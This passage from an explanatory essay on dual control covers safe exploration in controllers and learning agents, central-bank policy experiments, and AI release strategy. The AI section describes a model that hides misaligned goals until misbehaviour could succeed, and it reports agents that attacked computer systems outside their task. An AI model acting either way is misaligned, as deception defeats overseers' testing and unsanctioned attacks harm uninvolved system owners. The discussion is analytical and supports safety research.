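| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 1 | 4% | 956,000 |

Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, whereas a learning controller can keep it to order √T in the ordinary linear-quadratic problem. A longer run makes this worse because it tightens the limit on risk without adding any evidence.

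The controller can be even worse off if wear can take any value from zero upwards. A very slightly worn device shows almost no sign of wear, but it would still overheat if the controller ran it at full power for long enough. The simple bound then rises from 18 to 50 percent of the oracle's reward.

Saligrama also proves the result for a linear system with quadratic costs, so it does not depend on the device's unusual reward. The system has two inputs, one of which uses up a hidden safety margin. The controller observes the regulated state perfectly but is not told which input is dangerous, and its regret is again proportional to T.

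### Getting the evidence in time

A better estimator can't help with the thermal device, because the data don't contain the evidence it would need. The engineer has to change the experiment or relax the requirements.

Suppose the device cools, regaining 0.01 units of headroom at each step. The controller can then keep sending modest commands, and the available evidence becomes 1 + 0.005·T nats. It reaches 18.4 nats after about 3,500 steps, which leaves about 6,500 of the 10,000 steps for running at full power.

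A sensor that measures the headroom itself, with the same noise, can help even more. The controller gives one full command and then waits. A healthy device still has a headroom of 2 and a worn one has 1, so each further reading adds half a nat, and fewer than forty readings are enough. The original sensor shows the effect of a command only while the controller is giving it, so waiting adds nothing.

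Limited evidence can also rule out some dangers without identifying the true one. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components has a fault, and the controller can inspect one component per step for 36 steps before it must act. It must then protect every component it hasn't cleared, and output falls in proportion to the number protected. In 100,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the controller had an average of 3.6 uncleared components left and identified the faulty one in 11 percent of runs. It earned 0.39 per step, compared with 0.16 for a controller that protects all eight and 1 for one that knows where the fault is.

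Saligrama notes that the bound need not apply if the safety rule limits the total amount of violation instead of the probability that any violation occurs. A controller may then gather the missing evidence by committing a few small violations.

### When safe operation is informative

Safety constraints don't always slow learning this much. Saligrama cites earlier designs whose regret grows as T^(2/3) or √T on constrained linear-quadratic problems. In those problems, safe operation keeps producing useful data.

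In a simple braking example, a vehicle starts one unit of distance from a wall, and the controller chooses an initial speed and then brakes as hard as possible. The stopping distance is v²/(2θ), where v is the initial speed and the braking strength θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. After each stop, the vehicle returns to the start. The reward is the initial speed, so if θ is 1, the best choice is √2, or about 1.41.

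A speed of 1 is safe for every possible θ, and each stop gives a reading of θ with a standard deviation of 0.3. The controller can repeat this experiment without limit. It calculates a range that very probably contains θ and chooses the speed that would be safe if θ were at the lower end. After 100 stops, the average reading has a standard deviation of 0.03. Setting the lower end 0.07 below the average then gives a 1 percent chance of hitting the wall on the next run. If the average is exactly right, the chosen speed is 1.36.

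The margin has to be somewhat wider to cover all T runs together. It still shrinks roughly as 1/√t, and the lost speed is proportional to the margin, so total regret is of order √(T·log T). A controller that stayed at a speed of 1 would lose 0.41 on every run. Saligrama simulated 20,000 sequences of 5,000 runs, and the learning controller never hit the wall.

Certainty-equivalence control fails here because it chooses the speed that would stop the vehicle exactly at the wall if the estimate were correct. Half of all estimates are too high, so each run has a 50 percent chance of ending in a collision. More readings make the collisions gentler but don't reduce that chance. The chance of at least one collision is 82 percent by the 11th run and 94 percent by the 101st. Certainty equivalence does so well in unconstrained problems because a small error in either direction does little harm.

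Saligrama's guarantee for the braking controller requires the designer to know a range that contains θ, the size of the noise and which direction is safe (weaker brakes always require a lower speed). It also requires that the brakes not change and that the vehicle be able to return to the same starting point. Saligrama leaves open how to extend the method to several unknown parameters or to systems that can't be restarted.

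### Agents that try everything

The thermal device has one known danger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that knows almost nothing about its surroundings and can't rule out any environment whose behavior a computer program could generate. The agent chooses actions and receives observations, along with rewards between 0 and 1.

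An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current position. This requirement is weak in that an agent caught in a trap still meets it, since no other policy could do better from there. Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

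The proof first shows that an agent that is optimal in every environment must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps facing the same situation but, after trying a certain sequence of actions there ten times, never tries it again. Its whole experience would fit an environment in which the eleventh attempt brings the highest possible reward forever, and in that environment its behavior would stay far from optimal. The agent therefore can't stop at ten attempts, or at any other number.

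If some sequence of actions has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 percent, and it will make infinitely many. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunity stops arising. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation because they argue that an agent in the real world can lose every means of destroying itself only by losing most of its ability to act. The label fits some cases badly. They concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself, and the definition would also cover an agent behind good guardrails.

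The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly the highest reward forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020.

The harm comes from requiring a controller to be optimal in every conceivable environment, and a Bayesian dual controller does not meet that requirement. Like the manager who turned down an unpromising trial, it may stop experimenting permanently once it expects the drawbacks to outweigh the benefits. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the danger of trying everything.

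Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes that environments are ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out traps, because the agent can recover from every mistake. The tank without a rim has much the same property. Cohen and colleagues point out that wrongly assuming bell-curve noise often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse, but wrongly assuming ergodicity may make it fail catastrophically.

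### A mentor and a pessimist

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from the result. In the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it defers falls to zero.

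They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee's average reward was higher than that of its mentor or of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee used the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The comparison with the other agents favors Mentee, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were.

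Mentee's designers have to find a mentor they trust not to cause the harm they fear, and the mentor's policy must be among those Mentee considers possible. Even then, only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness. The agent keeps its most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it too learns from a mentor, and it also matches the mentor's performance in the long run.

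The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. If the share is high enough, the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause such an event is as close to 1 as the designers like, though the mentor might still cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event they fear, but it must be no more complex than a limit they choose beforehand. The guarantee therefore applies to unprecedented successes as well as disasters.

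The guarantee holds only if the true environment is among the agent's models, and it requires a lot of computation. If the models are general enough to cover almost any environment, nobody can carry out the calculation exactly. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep the same properties.

### Probing with a verified backup

Engineers who know the form of a system's equations can check a probe before they allow it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Dual-gatekeeper, a method that generates several informative manoeuvres of different lengths each time it replans. It pairs each manoeuvre with a backup plan that continues the mission without exploring. Every manoeuvre ends by switching to a safe continuation.

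The method rejects a pair of plans unless both pass a safety check. It also rejects a manoeuvre if its predicted extra cost would take the total for exploration over a fixed limit. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that should narrow the range of the unknown parameters most, with a preference for quick results. If none remains, the vehicle follows a backup or continues with its previous plan.

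In the strict version of the method, a plan must be safe for every parameter value still in the range, so the controller never commits in Saligrama's sense. It can still make progress because Naveed and colleagues assume that disturbances have a known maximum size, so a measurement can rule out parameter values completely. The same assumption would solve the problem with the thermal device. If its sensor were never wrong by more than 0.4, one full command would give a reading of at most 0.4 from a healthy device and at least 0.6 from a worn one.

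Naveed and colleagues tested the strict version on a simulated drone with unknown air drag. They tested a second version, which tolerates a small probability of failure, on a simulated racing car with unknown tire grip. The comparison included a controller that never learns, one that learns passively and one that receives a bonus for gaining information:

| Time to finish, in seconds | No learning | Passive | Information bonus | Dual-gatekeeper |
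|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, course 1 | 18.68 | 10.78 | 13.98 | 9.96 |
| Drone, course 2 | 16.00 | 11.76 | 11.96 | 11.64 |
| Drone, course 3 | 15.94 | 11.70 | 11.92 | 11.54 |
| Racing car, one lap | 244.85 | 77.10 | 77.90 | 76.40 |

Passive learning alone gives most of the improvement. Dual-gatekeeper was 8 percent faster than passive learning on the first drone course, but only about 1 percent faster in the other three tests. With dual-gatekeeper, the car spent 10.5 seconds of its lap driving to gather information, compared with 71 seconds with the information bonus.

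The racing car's safety check simulates each plan 1,000 times, with grip values and disturbances drawn at random from their ranges. It accepts the plan if the results give enough confidence that the failure rate is below a set tolerance. Naveed and colleagues tried three tolerances on a slippery track. With a tolerance of 1 percent, the accepted plan had failed in none of its simulations, and the car stayed within its limits. With 5 percent, the accepted plan had failed in 22 simulations, and with 10 percent, in 66. In both cases, the car then exceeded the force that its tires could transmit.

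These violations are less surprising than the percentages make them look. The true grip was 0.45, the bottom of a range that ran up to 0.58, and failures were probably most common there. The failure rate averaged over the whole range can be acceptable even when the rate at the lowest grip is not. Requiring the constraint to hold under every model would rule out this averaging. The certificate also covers only one planning step at a time, so it gives no failure rate for a whole lap.

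Dual-gatekeeper needs more prior knowledge than Mentee. The designer must supply the form of the equations, a range that contains the true parameters and a limit on the disturbances, and the controller must be able to measure the full state exactly. The controller also needs a safe backup plan. For the car, the plan is to drive slowly along the centre of the track, which must be safe for every level of grip in the range. If the method can't verify any backup plan at the start, it reports that the task is infeasible and stops.

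## Should governments experiment on an economy to learn how it works?

If Dual-gatekeeper can't verify a safe plan, it stops. A central bank can't stop in this way, because leaving the interest rate unchanged also affects prices and jobs. It has to act on an economy whose responses it knows only roughly, and anything it tries affects everyone who lives there. Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether a central bank should ever change the rate partly to learn how the economy responds.

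### A smaller dose

William Brainard's 1967 article, the usual starting point, concerns a single decision. Suppose a government wants to raise national income by 4 percent. It estimates that each unit of extra spending raises income by 2 percent, with a variance of 1. If it ignored the uncertainty, it would spend two units. Brainard's rule is

u = m·g / (m² + s)

where g is the gap to close, m the estimated effect and s its variance. The government should therefore spend 1.6 units. This is the cautious rule with no penalty on actions, and the numbers are those of the operator whose water was four centimetres low. If the government were unsure only about something its spending doesn't affect, such as next year's exports, it should still spend two units, as Theil's theorem implies.

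Central bankers took up the idea in the 1990s. As Alan Blinder, then vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, described the approach, policymakers work out what response would be right if there were no uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that he considered this extremely wise but admitted that the result is not robust. Jerome Powell, a later Federal Reserve chair quoted by the Banque de France, compared policy to a medicine of unknown potency and recommended starting with "a somewhat smaller dose".

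The advice can reverse when uncertainties are correlated. Suppose other disturbances to income have a standard deviation of 4 percent and tend to be bad when spending works well, with a correlation of −0.75. The covariance k is then −3, and the rule becomes

u = (m·g − k) / (m² + s)

The government should now spend 2.2 units, more than if it ignored the uncertainty. Spending is most powerful when income would otherwise fall furthest short, so there is less danger of overshooting.

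Uncertainty about persistence also calls for stronger action. In the running model, let b and U both be 1, and let a vary randomly from year to year around an average of 1. The best long-run rule corrects 62 percent of each deviation if a is always 1, and 69 percent if a has a standard deviation of 0.5. A deviation left in place may grow next year, and because the penalty is squared, the years in which it grows outweigh those in which it shrinks. The risk that inflation will reinforce itself is therefore a reason to act sooner. Svensson (2003), commenting on later work, cites a 2002 article by Ulf Söderström as an exception to Brainard's result.

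Whether a policy is cautious also depends on which variable is considered. In a model that Svensson uses, a central bank can offset a shock to output by letting inflation differ from what people expected. If the estimated effect of this unexpected inflation on output is 1, and the bank gives equal weight to its inflation and output goals, it moves inflation by half the size of the shock, which leaves half of the output gap. If the estimate also has a variance of 1, the bank moves inflation by only a third of the shock, which leaves two-thirds of the gap. The policy is then more cautious about inflation but protects output less.

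### What learning adds

Brainard's policymaker acts only once, so she has no later decision in which to use what she learns. In 1972 Edward Prescott let the policymaker act over several periods and computed her best policy numerically for a relationship with one unknown slope. According to Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation*, Prescott found that this policy hardly differed from the cautious one unless the estimated slope was statistically insignificant, meaning that the data couldn't rule out an effect of zero. Elizabeth Chase MacRae published a study of decisions with experimentation the same year, and Amman and Tucci (2018), in *How active is active learning*, credit her with the seminal work on the subject in economics.

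Günter Beck and Volker Wieland studied a version with memory in 2002. Amman and Kendrick restate the model in *Comparison of policy functions from optimal learning and adaptive control frameworks* (2014). It has the same form as the tank model, with a = 1, no penalty on actions and a noise variance of 1. The estimated gain is −0.5, with a variance of 0.25.

These numbers can describe a central bank. Let the state be the number of percentage points by which inflation exceeds its target, and the action the number of points by which unemployment exceeds its natural rate, at which inflation neither rises nor falls. The bank estimates that one extra point of unemployment for a year lowers inflation by half a point, but it could easily be nothing or a whole point. Åström's approximate formula for the optimal long-horizon law then gives these amounts of extra unemployment:

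| Inflation above target | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Dual, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.3 |

The amounts are large because the model puts no penalty on unemployment. Unlike the formula, Beck and Wieland also give each year 0.95 times the weight of the year before, so their optimal policy should probe somewhat less.

The size of the probe depends strongly on how uncertain the bank is. With inflation on target, halving the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the probe from 1.4 points to 0.4, and halving the standard deviation again cuts the probe to less than 0.1. An estimate normally counts as statistically significant once it is about twice its standard deviation, so the formula agrees with Prescott's finding.

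Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, found a similar pattern in a model where the bank knows neither the natural rate nor the effect of unemployment on inflation. The optimal policy was noticeably bolder than Brainard's rule, even when uncertainty was fairly low. It was still usually milder than certainty equivalence, consistent with Blinder's advice to do less. The exception was when uncertainty was very high and inflation was close to target.

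Larger models need approximations, such as Tse's algorithm. Tse presented it to economists at a workshop in Chicago in 1973, and David Kendrick developed it for economic models in a 1981 book. When Amman and Kendrick compared it with Wieland's numerical solution, the two solutions were close when the state was more than two units from its target. Nearer the target, Wieland's solution called for bolder action, and Amman and Kendrick could not yet explain why.

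A likely reason is that the algorithm leaves out later noise, which also kept it from probing when the tank was at its mark. Amman and Tucci (2017), in *The DUAL Approach in an Infinite Horizon Model*, extended the algorithm to an unlimited horizon. For Beck and Wieland's numbers, the resulting formula was almost the same as for two periods, differing mainly by a constant that doesn't affect the choice of action.

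### Policies that confirm their own mistakes

The case for experimenting is stronger when the policymaker has two unknowns. In one of Wieland's examples, the outcome is either 4 − x or −1 + x, plus noise with a variance of 1, where x is the policy setting and the target outcome is zero. The right setting is 4 if the first formula is true and 1 if the second is. A policymaker who gives them equal odds and looks only one period ahead chooses 2.5, where both formulas predict 1.5, so she misses her target by 1.5 on average and never finds out which formula is right.

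If she chose 4 once, the outcome would average either 0 or 3. Her expected squared miss would rise by 2.25 for one period, but she would probably learn which formula was true and could then avoid an equal loss in every later period.

In 1989 Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko described the beliefs such a policymaker can settle on. More data at her chosen setting must leave her belief unchanged, the average outcome she expects there must be correct, and the setting must be the best one given her belief. Belief in the true coefficients meets these conditions, but belief in many false ones can too.

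Wieland measured how often this matters when the intercept and slope can take any value. He simulated 1,000 runs with a true intercept of 4 and a true slope of −1, so the correct setting was 4. The policymaker began with estimates of 3 and −2. The table gives the share of runs in which her setting was still off by more than 1:

| Penalty on the instrument | Policy | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
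|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passive | 11% | 2.3% |
| None | Optimal | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | Passive | 38% | 25.4% |
| 0.3 | Optimal | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | Passive | 43.7% | 33.1% |

Without a penalty, the optimal policy lowered the average discounted loss by 31 percent, from 63.2 to 43.7. Wieland presents this as a reversal of Prescott's result. The results differ because any setting except zero reveals something about the slope when only the slope is unknown. If the intercept is unknown too, a policymaker who keeps the same setting learns the average outcome at that setting but not what another setting would do.

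However, the simulations also begin with very high uncertainty. The initial slope estimate of −2 has a standard deviation of 2, which leaves a 16 percent chance that the policy works in the opposite direction. Prescott would have expected experiments to be worthwhile there too.

In one run, the passive policymaker kept her setting near 1.4 for almost 40 periods and missed the target by about 2.6. A few informative outcomes then led her quickly to the right setting. An economist looking at the data afterwards could easily mistake this change in her beliefs for a change in the economy.

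Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, applied the idea to German reunification, which abruptly changed the economy the central bank was trying to steer. In his simulations, a bank that separated learning from control could let money growth and inflation run too high for a long time, as happened in Germany after 1990. Optimal learning made this less likely. The match with history is suggestive, but the German inflation could have other explanations.

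### How small the gain can be

Svensson and Williams (2007), in *Bayesian and Adaptive Optimal Policy under Model Uncertainty*, are less enthusiastic about experiments. In their model, the economy switches at random between several modes, each with its own equations, and nobody can observe the current mode directly. They compare a policymaker who never learns, one who updates her beliefs but plans as if she will learn nothing more, and one who takes future learning into account. The second never experiments deliberately, yet in many cases her policy is a good approximation to the third's. It is also much easier to compute than the third's, which is feasible to compute only in small models.

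Bar-Shalom's results for two models of the US economy support the same conclusion, since the probing term was negligible in both. Svensson also lists a 2001 study by Martin Ellison and Natacha Valla in which optimal learning made policy even milder than Brainard's rule. Svensson had not settled on an explanation, although Ellison and Valla's model treats uncertainty differently from Wieland's.

Deliberate experiments are therefore very valuable mainly when a government knows very little about what its policy instrument does and won't learn it from ordinary decisions. A country that has just reunified may be in that position. A central bank with decades of data on a stable economy would usually gain little from experiments, even if they raised no other objections.

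### The people in the experiment

Svensson and Williams mention that some people may find policy experiments objectionable. One reason is that an experiment harms people who never agreed to it. In the earlier example, the bank has inflation exactly on target and raises unemployment by 1.4 points to learn more. In a country with 30 million workers, that puts 420,000 people out of work for a year. Unlike patients invited to join a drug trial, workers can't refuse to take part. The loss function also adds up harms and benefits without recording who receives them, even though a worker who loses her job now may gain nothing from better policy ten years later.

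But a government that refuses to experiment also imposes its mistakes on people who didn't agree to them. The passive policymaker who missed her target for almost 40 periods never experimented, and the people in her economy would have been better off if she had.

An experiment can also be a modest change to something the bank would do anyway. When inflation is three points too high, the cautious bank already plans three points of extra unemployment. Raising that to 4.3 points increases the expected squared miss from 5.5 to 6.3 and cuts the remaining variance of the estimate from 0.077 to 0.045. This is easier to justify than disturbing an economy that is on target, where the probe would double the expected squared miss and leave a variance of 0.17. The extra unemployment is still a harm, and the model gives it no weight.

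Experimenting may also damage a central bank's credibility. People set wages and prices partly according to the inflation they expect, and a bank that misses its target on purpose may lose their trust. If they then expect higher inflation, the bank's task becomes harder. *Learning, Stabilization and Credibility* (Beck and Wieland, 2001) studies a bank whose choices depend on both uncertain parameters and these expectations. Wieland's earlier models leave out this interaction, so they may understate the harm from a probe.

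Avoiding experiments doesn't guarantee credibility, though. A central bank that lets inflation run too high for years because it misjudges the effect of its instrument will also lose trust. Caution can also send a damaging signal. Wieland cites work by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy on a central bank that tries to end a recession with a small rate cut. Investors expect further cuts and postpone projects, so the small cut may achieve nothing.

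Recessions, oil shocks and changes of government already make economic data vary, and if they vary enough, a deliberate experiment may add little. Suppose the noise in inflation has a standard deviation of one point and a central bank wants to know the effect of unemployment on inflation to within 0.1. If unemployment typically differs from its natural rate by 1.5 points, ordinary data will give that precision in about 44 years. If the bank stabilizes the economy well and the typical difference is only half a point, it will take 400 years.

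Both figures assume that the effect stays the same, that the bank knows the natural rate and that nothing else moves unemployment and inflation together. But Wieland reports that a typical 95 percent confidence interval for the US natural rate in 1990 was about 2.5 percentage points wide, despite decades of data. If the economy keeps changing, old data also become less useful, and a policymaker may have reason to experiment repeatedly. Wieland examines this case in *Learning and Control*.

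The most difficult objection is that people can react differently to a policy when they know it is an experiment. A valve responds the same way whether or not the operator is testing it, but firms and households respond to what they think a policy means. If they recognize a rise in interest rates as a three-month test, they may wait for it to end. The central bank would then measure the effect of a temporary rise and could badly underestimate the effect of a lasting one. More generally, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976, relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

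This weakens the evidence from ordinary policy too. Wieland describes a study by Kenneth Kasa in which a central bank believes, wrongly, that it can permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Its policy can produce data that reinforce the belief, so the bank may never discover the error if it never tries another policy.

Secrecy would make the test more realistic, since people would respond as they do to any other change in rates. But it would also take away their chance to object, and the bank would lose credibility if they found out. Svensson and Williams avoid this problem by assuming that the public as a whole has the same information as the policymaker. A real central bank would have to choose between announcing the experiment, which may change the result, and hiding it from the people it harms.

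## Does dual control describe acting on an AI system that is poorly understood?

A company that releases an AI model has some of the central bank's difficulties. It can't be sure how the model will behave or what people will do with it, it learns partly by letting them use it, and much of the harm from a mistake falls on others. Dual control describes the structure of the release decision well, but it is less useful for deciding how far to probe. Its calculations need a prior or an agreed set of models, and a system that stays roughly the same over time and behaves the same whether or not it is being measured.

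The correspondence is an analogy. The authors who disagree about how to develop AI do so in their own terms, so to describe their proposals as probes or caution is to interpret them. The closest counterparts are these:

| Dual control | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| System | A model together with the people and software that use it |
| State | Who has access now, what they rely on the model for, and which safeguards are in place |
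| Unknown parameters | The model's dispositions (how it tends to act in different situations) and the effects of its use |
| Control actions | Training, testing, release and restriction |
| Caution | Withholding access or particular abilities |
| Probe | A test, or a release to a limited group |

Staged release is the clearest example of a probe. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size over about nine months and looked for misuse along the way.

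An invented example shows what a stage can add. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has only a 10 percent chance of seeing it. A thousand users who each have ten conversations a day would have 300,000 in a month, which raises the chance to 95 percent, with about three harmful answers expected. At a billion conversations a day, the model would give 10,000 harmful answers a day. A developer who withholds the model entirely avoids this harm but also gets none of this evidence, like a cautious controller that has turned off.

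A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can't undo the release, because anyone can keep a copy. Anything the developer learns about the model afterwards comes too late to inform the decision to publish.

### Many trials or one

OpenAI has long argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from how people use each one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive at a single decisive moment. It now expects a continuous series of systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. The policy allows for stopping, as *Our principles* anticipates periods when the company will have to work with governments and other developers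 to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can experiment only before an AI is able to overpower humanity. After that point, they say, the developers' methods have to work on the first attempt, because nobody would be left to correct a failure. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs when conditions in space turn out to be different.

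The difficulty resembles that of the tank operator who always corrected by half a turn per centimetre and so could not tell one pair of coefficients from another. While developers can still shut a model down, it will behave well if it shares their goals, but it may also behave well if it has other goals and nothing to gain yet from misbehaving. If both kinds of model are equally likely to pass every test, then by Bayes' rule no number of passed tests changes the odds between them. To tell them apart, the developers would have to vary whether misbehavior could succeed, and they can't do that safely.

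The argument is weaker if dangerous dispositions appear early, in systems too weak to do lasting damage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, describes such a case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei believes that more capable agents with similar dispositions could have caused a catastrophe.

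Iterative deployment relies on warnings of this kind, and this incident shows that they can occur. But it came from agents that misbehaved as soon as they had the chance. It is poor evidence about a model that would wait for a better opportunity, because such a model would not have caused the incident.

### Does information come from waiting or from use?

Economists have studied a related question about the whole economy. They focus less on what goals an AI model might have and more on how society learns about harm.

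Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a new technology that raises productivity in many sectors but that people may also misuse. Society learns about the risk over time. The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. Firms won't choose this pace on their own if they don't bear all the damage they cause.

The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds, counterintuitively, that faster growth in a technology's productivity calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to that productivity. This is probably because faster growth makes a mistake more damaging, so it becomes more valuable to learn more before committing. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarizes the paper's tentative policy advice as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions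 in particular sectors.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies that this kind of advice depends on how regulators learn. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) shows that if regulators learn about harms only from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, because they can discover the harms and react to them sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

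An invented example, much simpler than either model, shows how the advice changes. A technology is equally likely to be harmless, in which case it brings a benefit of 10 a year, or harmful, in which case it brings a loss of 8 a year. The government is planning for ten years. Either research will reveal the truth within a year whatever the government does, or only a year of use will reveal it. If adoption is reversible, the government withdraws a harmful technology as soon as it knows. Otherwise the losses continue until the end. These are the expected totals:

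| | Time reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, adopt now | 46 | 46 |
| Reversible, wait a year | 45 | 41 |
| Irreversible, adopt now | 10 | 10 |
| Irreversible, wait a year | 45 | 9 |

Waiting is much better only when adoption is irreversible and the truth about the system will emerge over time without anyone using it. If people can learn the truth only by using the system, waiting a year just loses a year of benefits.

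The table leaves out a small trial, which dual control would suggest. Suppose adoption is irreversible and we can learn only from use, but a year at a tenth of full scale reveals the truth. The expected total is then 41.5, more than four times the total for immediate full adoption. In an article for Business and Finance, Gans similarly recommends small-scale experiments over a general pause. Such experiments can uncover harms while the damage is still limited.

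A small trial helps only if the question can be answered at a small scale. A school can find out in a term whether pupils who use a chatbot stop doing their own work, but a pilot project in one town can't show what happens to wages when every employer in the country adopts the same technology.

Years without an accident can mislead in the same way, because a safe record under light use is weak evidence about heavy use. Suppose a technology has an even chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one used everywhere would cause a visible accident in 20 percent of years. After five years without an accident, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50 to 25 percent. If people had used it a tenth as much, and a dangerous one would then have caused an accident in only 2 percent of years, the same five years would lower the probability only to 47 percent.

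Gans's argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because it depends on people discovering harms in time to react. In the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares fear, using the system would reveal the truth too late for anyone to act on it. If the loss were the end of humanity rather than 8 a year, no benefit in the table would justify even the small trial, unless the trial was too small to cause the disaster but still informative about it. They deny that such a trial exists.

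### Limits that rise in steps

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed that developers approach the danger in steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building smarter AI while limiting how far it exceeds people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the two principles behind the proposal. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer may pass each limit only after showing that it has enough safeguards.

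The suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. Constantin says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

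The plan partly resembles the braking controller that raised its speed only as it learned how strong its brakes were. But that controller could calculate a safe speed from an equation for stopping distance, and nobody has an equation that connects perplexity with danger. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply or what would happen if one didn't.

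Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. He uses pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and considers it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

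The loss does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems and completing tasks. According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

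Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model built without the letter Z could still be extremely capable, though it would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing progress.

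Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models with published weights, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies' unpublished models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially once developers can improve their models only at fixed perplexity.

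Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking these would come closer to limiting what matters, but it would not settle how good the safeguards have to be at each level.

Anthropic also voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The company used the time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei's essay also proposes legislation that would include speed limits and independent evaluators with employee-level access. Whether any such delay is worthwhile depends on how much developers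 can learn while they hold a model back.

### Learning without release

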